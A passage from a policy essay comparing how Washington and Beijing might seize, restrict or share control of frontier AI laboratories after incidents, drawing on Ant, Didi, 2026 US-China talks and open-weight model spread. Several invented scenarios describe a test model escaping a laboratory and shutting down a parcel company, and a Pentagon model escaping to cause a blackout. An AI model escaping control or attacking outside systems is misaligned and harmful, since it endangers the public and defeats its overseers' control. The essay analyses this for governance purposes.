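Small shareholdings can add to these tools. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. An ordinary 5% stake in OpenAI would give the US government less influence than that.

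The Chinese state also depends on the companies. China Daily (2025) reports that the national emergency command headquarters uses a model called Jiu'an as its "intelligent brain", and that Jiu'an is built on a model from DeepSeek, a private laboratory. If a DeepSeek model were suspected of causing an incident, the officials in charge of the response might be relying on a closely related model.

### The case against seizure

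Because Beijing has so many levers, The Cairo Review argues, it has less need to take ownership than Washington might. Officials can make a private laboratory behave like a national asset while leaving its formal independence intact. The essay gives five conditions under which they would consider harder measures:

1. A laboratory or model becomes strategically indispensable but resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security uses.
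2. A major safety or political incident occurs, such as serious cyber misuse, help with biological weapons, large-scale unrest or the spread of politically sensitive information beyond the censors' control.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten access to chips and models.
4. The United States or an ally crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
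5. The state loses control over computing power because leading laboratories use foreign data centers or foreign ownership structures.

Both the grid attack and a serious laboratory accident would meet the second condition. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would begin with stricter licensing, compulsory government access, control over computing power and direct instructions to managers. It would formally nationalize only if these measures failed or if one company had become both essential and unmanageable. Political incidents that Washington would hardly consider emergencies would also meet the second condition. A Chinese laboratory could lose more of its independence over a model that helped millions of people get around censorship than over a moderately damaging cyberattack.

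The essay also argues that state control could harm frontier research in China, which depends on young engineers who can change jobs, on open research networks and on competition among companies in several cities. A laboratory that had to report to bureaucrats could lose its best people and work more slowly, even with privileged access to state computers. China's policy documents support this reading, since they emphasize pay, mobility and support for private companies. Players in the Intelligence Rising games were quicker to nationalize companies when they represented China, but that may reflect their assumptions more than how Beijing would act.

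### Ant, Didi and Anbang

The Chinese government's treatment of private technology companies since 2020 mostly fits the argument. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulators the month before. Ant had to reorganize its business under the central bank's supervision, and Ma later gave up control, but the company stayed in private hands.

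The ride-hailing company Didi went public in New York on June 30, 2021, reportedly after the CAC had urged it to wait. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and within the week it had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022 and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion, and its app returned to app stores in January 2023. The company kept its private owners. The CAC moved about as fast as the US Commerce Department did against Anthropic, but its restriction on new downloads lasted 18 months, while the Commerce Department's restriction lasted 18 days.

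These campaigns were expensive. Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, lost more than half its market value between October 2020 and the end of 2021, and investors became wary of Chinese technology companies. Officials accepted those losses but may also have learned from them, because Beijing has spent the years since trying to reassure private companies. An AI laboratory that the government needs in a race with the United States would have more bargaining power than a ride-hailing company.

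In 2018 the Chinese government took outright control of Anbang, a private insurer that had borrowed heavily to buy foreign assets, and prosecuted its chairman. A largely state-owned company later took over its main businesses. Regulators feared that Anbang's collapse would spread, so it fits the essay's description of a company both important and unmanageable. But an AI laboratory differs from an insurer because a caretaker would have to keep its researchers, not just manage its assets.

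### The same two incidents in both countries

Suppose the January grid attack happens in a Chinese province as well as in the United States, each time with a model from a domestic company that keeps its weights private. Suppose also that in each country, a model being tested at a leading laboratory escapes and shuts down a parcel company for two days, without hurting anyone. Both incidents are invented.

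| | Grid attack in China | Grid attack in the US | Laboratory accident in China | Laboratory accident in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | National regulators should know within 90 minutes | Officials could order a withdrawal within a day or two | Hours for the parcel company's report, perhaps days to find the source | Perhaps days to find the source, as in July |
| Lead institution | The province, with the CAC and police; central leaders if it spreads | The White House, acting through Commerce; the FBI pursues the hackers | Probably the province and the CAC | The laboratory at first, then the White House task force |
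| Public disclosure | An official press conference, normally within 24 hours | Company statements, leaks and lawsuits | A short official statement, or silence | The companies' own accounts, then demands for records |
| The company | Suspended service, penalties and closer state supervision | A withdrawn model and new promises to the government | Inspections and possible punishment of managers | Outside reviews and state investigations |

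China would have advantages in taking control after the grid attack. The state owns the main grid operators, so officials would have the victims' records from the start, and the CAC could suspend the model without relying on a broad reading of an export law. The six million people without power would be below the draft guide's threshold of 10 million, but the losses would almost certainly put the attack in the top category. The American developer would be better able to resist, because it could sue, talk to reporters and appeal to Congress.

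The laboratory accident would be harder for both governments to handle. China's 2023 rules apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory is still testing. If the damage was serious enough, the parcel company would have to report it within a few hours, but it might not know that an AI caused it. A Chinese laboratory could easily take as long as OpenAI did in July to connect its model to the break-in. If its managers expected personal punishment, they would have a stronger reason to keep quiet, although the rules promise leniency to those who report.

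The public would learn different things in each country. In a national emergency in China, the Party's propaganda department can manage announcements with the agency in charge. After the most serious incidents, the State Council sends investigators or the leadership authorizes a department to lead the inquiry, and the results are supposed to be made public. American officials have no general duty to publish such results, but journalists reconstructed much of the argument behind the June order within days.

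The evidence for China is much weaker than the evidence for the United States. It consists of written rules, a mild episode with OpenClaw and cases from other industries, and there is no public account of Chinese leaders making an emergency decision about a frontier model. Covid is the best reason not to trust the written rules. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly to national authorities, but local officials in Wuhan reportedly held back early cases in the winter of 2019–20, and police reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues. Then, on January 23, 2020, the government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. An AI emergency could follow the same course, with local officials concealing the incident and the central government then responding abruptly and very forcefully.

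### How each side could misread the other

Each government might see the other's emergency measures as preparation for conflict. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the work of the company's engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let private values limit its use of a strategic technology. The essay predicts that Beijing will interpret the June withdrawal of Fable 5 in much the same way. Many American analysts consider Chinese laboratories effectively nationalized, although the essay finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry.

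An incident would give China and the United States more opportunities to misread each other. If the NSA sent guards to American laboratories after the grid attack, it might be doing so to prevent theft, but Chinese intelligence would see a spy agency stationed at the laboratories that hold the country's best models. If Beijing set up a national command body, American intelligence would see military officers on it. China's emergency plan also allows officers to join such a body after a flood, so their presence would reveal little about what Beijing wanted from the laboratory.

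Misreadings like these could cause real takeovers. The essay lists evidence of an American breakthrough among its five conditions for harder measures in China, and a Chinese breakthrough among its triggers for tighter control in the United States. If Beijing mistook the NSA's guards for the start of a secret weapons project, it might take over a laboratory, and Washington could then cite that takeover as a reason to tighten its own control further. The danger is greatest when neither side knows who caused the incident. The players in RAND's exercises also most wanted a back channel in that situation.

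### The 2026 talks

China and the United States have started to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Negotiators from both governments had discussed AI by September 21, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to open the channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

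The arrangement is closer to what the United States wanted, which was a narrow focus on safety and warnings. China had long favored broad international rules. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a journalist asked China's foreign ministry on September 28 whether Beijing was changing its position. The spokesman didn't answer directly but repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum.

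Treasury Secretary Bessent described the plans in more detail on November 10. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and described a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The two countries could also discuss misuse by terrorists and criminals. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask whether they could contain it together in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University.

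When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI, Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement could reduce the risk of an automated war, but it does not settle which humans control the models. Xi also called for cooperation on AI security, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami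 in mid-December.

The incident channel is the most useful result so far, but it isn't clear how it will work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Staffing matters because a call between the Treasury and the CAC would suit a software accident, but if a Chinese power station had just gone offline, Beijing would want to hear from someone who could speak for the NSA and the Pentagon.

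The governments also can't use the channel to share information they don't have. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese company, Washington could warn Beijing only after the developer had noticed and told someone. In July that would have taken nine days, and by then Chinese officials might well have settled on their own explanation.

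## Incidents that spread control instead of concentrating it

An incident can also leave Washington and Beijing with less control than before. After the grid attack, for example, American officials might withdraw the model within a day, and its foreign customers might then switch to one that nobody can withdraw.

Control can spread through capability, when more people can run, modify or build powerful models, or through oversight, when more institutions can inspect what a developer or government is doing and delay or block it. Spreading one doesn't spread the other. If a court, a regulator and an auditor must all approve a release, they share oversight, but they can do nothing about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

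| What happens after the incident | Does capability spread? | Does oversight spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Users abroad turn to open-weight models | Yes, as long as developers keep publishing | No; Washington loses influence and Beijing may gain some |
| A model's weights leak | Yes, permanently for that model | No |
| Congress, courts or states rein in a government at fault | No | Yes |
| Staff leave to found or join rivals | Yes, if the rivals can get enough chips | Hardly |
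| Cloud providers, insurers and auditors gain a veto | No | Yes, among a few private organizations |

### Customers who look elsewhere

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without notice. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose more than 30% on the next trading day, the same day it released GLM-5.2. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean startup, said his country should become as self-reliant as it could. But Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, which would leave it just as exposed to Washington. The Cairo Review expects each new American restriction to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because their users don't have to worry about losing access.

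Usage data from OpenRouter, an American service that developers use to switch between hundreds of models, seem to support this. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than double the figure a month earlier. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of tokens handled by open-weight models from any country rose from 31% to 78% over the year to late November.

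The order probably explains only a small part of this growth. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models had led on OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row by November 22, so their lead began about six weeks before the order. Users also had a strong financial reason to switch, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Growth continued long after Fable 5 returned on July 1. Fear of another withdrawal could have contributed, but the low prices would have been enough.

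Token counts also exaggerate the shift in influence. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share mainly in repetitive automation, which uses a lot of tokens but doesn't need the best model. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, notes that the figures leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms and private installations. They therefore miss some use of closed models as well as the use of open models on private installations.

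The best objection is that this kind of dispersal depends on Beijing. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support among Chinese legal scholars for a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would normally keep the most sensitive ones private. One of those scholars expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that the models' popularity helps China's bid to lead in writing international rules. Users who leave an American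 company for Chinese models may therefore spread capability while helping Beijing gain influence over the rules.

The US government has responded cautiously so far. Officials have considered procurement restrictions and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), and in 2025 the Commerce Department considered blacklisting several Chinese laboratories. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so by October 2026. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule was meant to discourage that use without angering industry or Beijing. After a deadly attack with a Chinese model, a president would probably worry much less about angering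 either.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take down copies but could not undo the leak. That July, it released the next version for almost anyone to use.

A leak from a leading closed laboratory would matter more than most deliberate releases, because open models are somewhat behind closed ones. A thief who published the weights of an unreleased American model would remove that lag in a day. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, so public scores may overstate how capable open models are.

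Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs hardware to use them on a large scale. For the most capable open models, hardware that can run them at full capacity can cost millions of dollars, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A leak would therefore help governments, companies and well-funded criminals much more than individuals. It would also give officials a reason to guard the next model, so custody of later models could move toward the NSA even if the leaked one spread widely.

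### When the government or its favorite is at fault

The case for giving the government more control is weaker if its own system caused the harm. If a model the Pentagon runs on a classified network had escaped and caused the January blackout, Congress could hardly have given the Pentagon more authority without explaining why the Pentagon deserved it.

A smaller incident in 2017 spread oversight a little, mostly within the US executive branch. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built a hacking tool around it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations. Senators proposed a law on when agencies must tell companies about such flaws, but Congress didn't pass it. In November the White House published rules that gave several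 departments, including Commerce and Treasury, a say in whether to disclose a flaw, though the NSA continued to run the secretariat for the process.

After Senate investigators revealed in 1975 and 1976 that the intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for years, both chambers of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires the government to get a special court's approval before it wiretaps people in the United States for foreign intelligence. These reforms followed the Watergate scandal, when Congress was unusually willing to confront presidents.

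If the fault lay with a laboratory that the federal government owned shares in or relied on, state officials would have a strong reason to investigate. Unlike the federal government, a state wouldn't lose money if those shares fell in value. But Congress could override state AI laws, and voters could not change Congress or the president until November 2028. Courts can rule only on cases people bring to them.

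Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because none of these institutions can respond until they learn that the government's system was at fault, and the officials responsible would hold most of the evidence. The reforms of the 1970s came only after years of hidden abuse. Such reforms can also be short-lived. In 2026, officials reversed the division of the offshore drilling regulator.

### Staff who leave for rivals

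Researchers can take a laboratory's knowledge elsewhere if they object to how it handled an incident or to a government takeover. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Within a few years, Anthropic was one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. An order that barred foreign nationals from frontier models, as the June order did, could also lead some researchers to join laboratories abroad.

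However, new laboratories need enormous amounts of computing power, which few companies can supply. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. If the staff had left, their move would have concentrated capability further in one of the world's largest companies. A wave of resignations after an incident is most likely to spread capability if the staff divide among several well-funded rivals.

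### Private vetoes

Cloud providers can refuse to host a model, and they can report a fault to officials, as Amazon did in June, so The Cairo Review calls them possible "quasi-regulators". But frontier laboratories depend on only a handful of providers, some of which sell competing models. The providers also want government contracts, so in an emergency they might do whatever the White House asked.

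Insurers could gain a veto if lenders or large customers refused to deal with an uninsured developer. But private insurers may withdraw after a catastrophe. After September 11, many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of the losses from future attacks. If an AI disaster had the same effect, the government would carry more of the risk and could demand more control in return. The richest laboratories might also cover their own losses.

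Outside auditors can find faults that a developer would prefer to hide, but they spread knowledge more readily than authority. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's internal controls after the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors usually need the company's permission to look, and they can't stop a release unless a law, an insurer or a major customer requires a good report.

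### Leicht's case for divided security

In *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht makes a detailed case for dividing control of frontier AI. He thinks governments will inevitably tighten their control because the security risks are real and no frightened politician will accept a developer's assurance that jailbreaks are rare. He wants security measures that share power among institutions, so that officials have a better option in each crisis than centralizing control further.

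Leicht wants civilian bodies such as CAISI to stay involved. Once information about models is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and clearances to handle it, so their control reinforces itself. He also favors protecting whistleblowers and creating an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board.

He wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. A later law might be better written, but the executive would gain more power while Congress worked on it. Laws that Congress passes during a crisis also tend to strengthen the executive, and he cites the PATRIOT Act of 2001 as a warning.

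**Government and third parties.** Independent evaluators would test models for dangerous abilities. If they became better at this than the NSA, the agency could no longer claim it had to do the testing because nobody else could. Leicht thinks many officials would welcome the help because they don't want responsibility for every strange new risk.

All of this spreads oversight, but Leicht is more pessimistic about spreading capability, because users can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. He suggests that supporters of open models should fund research on removing dangerous abilities in a way that users can't easily reverse. If that worked, governments could tolerate wider access to a model's other abilities.

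A practical weakness of the proposal is that evaluators depend on access that companies grant and officials can cut off, so they could lose it when their findings were most inconvenient. Leicht concedes that his measures would not stop a determined government. They are meant to give reluctant officials a reason not to take over.

### Divided authority in an emergency

The surveillance court created in 1978 is a useful test of how well such arrangements last. Within weeks of September 11, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without the court's approval. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials refused to approve part of the program, and Bush changed it when they threatened to resign. The public learned of the program in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalized much of the practice and protected the telephone companies that had helped.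 The outside check failed for years, while officials inside the executive branch who knew about the program had some success in restraining it.

This supports Leicht's emphasis on keeping several agencies involved, because an institution can't object to something it doesn't know about. It gives less reason to rely on independent evaluators, because officials could easily exclude them from classified work after an attack.

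Divided authority would probably last longer if it did not slow the first response, because officials would have less reason to ignore the law. One model is Carter's reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which let the chair act alone in an emergency. Conner's proposed temporary presidential power over releases would work similarly. Temporary powers can still be renewed for years, though. Congress set parts of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005 but kept renewing them, and it let the last three lapse only in 2020.

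### Whether the next incident would reverse it

Some people may see dispersal as a temporary stage before stronger central control. On this view, if more people have powerful models, someone will eventually cause an incident that is harder to contain, and frightened governments will respond more forcefully than they would have the first time.

Further incidents seem likely. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026, though most may be trivial. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. Open models can also contribute to attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3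 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

Leicht adds a reason to expect the centralized response to last. A government that controls the most advanced AI and the chips could use that AI to watch for rival projects, monitor how people use chips and stay ahead of others. Earlier governments couldn't use printing presses to find and stop other printers.

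However, no government order would erase the copies of GLM 5.3 that people have already downloaded. Washington could block new releases, restrict chips and make cloud providers screen their customers, but it could not do this in China, where companies increasingly use domestic chips. A lockdown of open models would therefore need Beijing's cooperation. Webster thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases. He also notes that Chinese officials may expect American laboratories to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to act. Without Beijing's cooperation, Washington might tighten its control over American laboratories while AI capabilities kept spreading elsewhere.

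An incident can also increase demand for open models. Hugging Face relied on one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in, and running the model on its own computers also kept the attackers' data and any stolen credentials inside the company. But people who see the same danger can draw opposite conclusions from it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the break-in alongside two open letters, one defending open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development.

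Over a long enough period, some incident will almost certainly bring a central response, but this doesn't show that the response will be permanent. Suppose that in any year of dispersed control there is a 20% chance of a shift to central control, and that in any year of central control there is a 10% chance of a shift back. Both figures are invented. In the long run, control would be dispersed for this share of the time:

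0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 1/3

If central control never broke up, the share would fall to zero. Whether dispersal is temporary therefore depends on how rarely governments give power back, as well as on how often incidents happen.

### What would make dispersal last

AI capability would be most likely to stay dispersed if developers in several countries published models close to the frontier, because no single government could stop the supply. Enough people would also need their own computers to run the models, or a few cloud providers could shut most users out. Defenders would have to keep pace with attackers so that an ordinary incident did not become a national emergency. Jackson points out that much of this work doesn't depend on national AI policy, because companies, infrastructure operators, and local and state governments can prepare to withstand failures.

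Dispersed oversight requires Congress to pass a law before the emergency. The institutions that share authority would need their own staff and money and the right to see the evidence, including classified evidence. The president would need to be able to act quickly without bypassing them. It would also help if officials benefited from sharing the decision. A president who alone approves a model will be blamed if it later kills people, which may be the best reason for a president to want an independent evaluator to approve it too.
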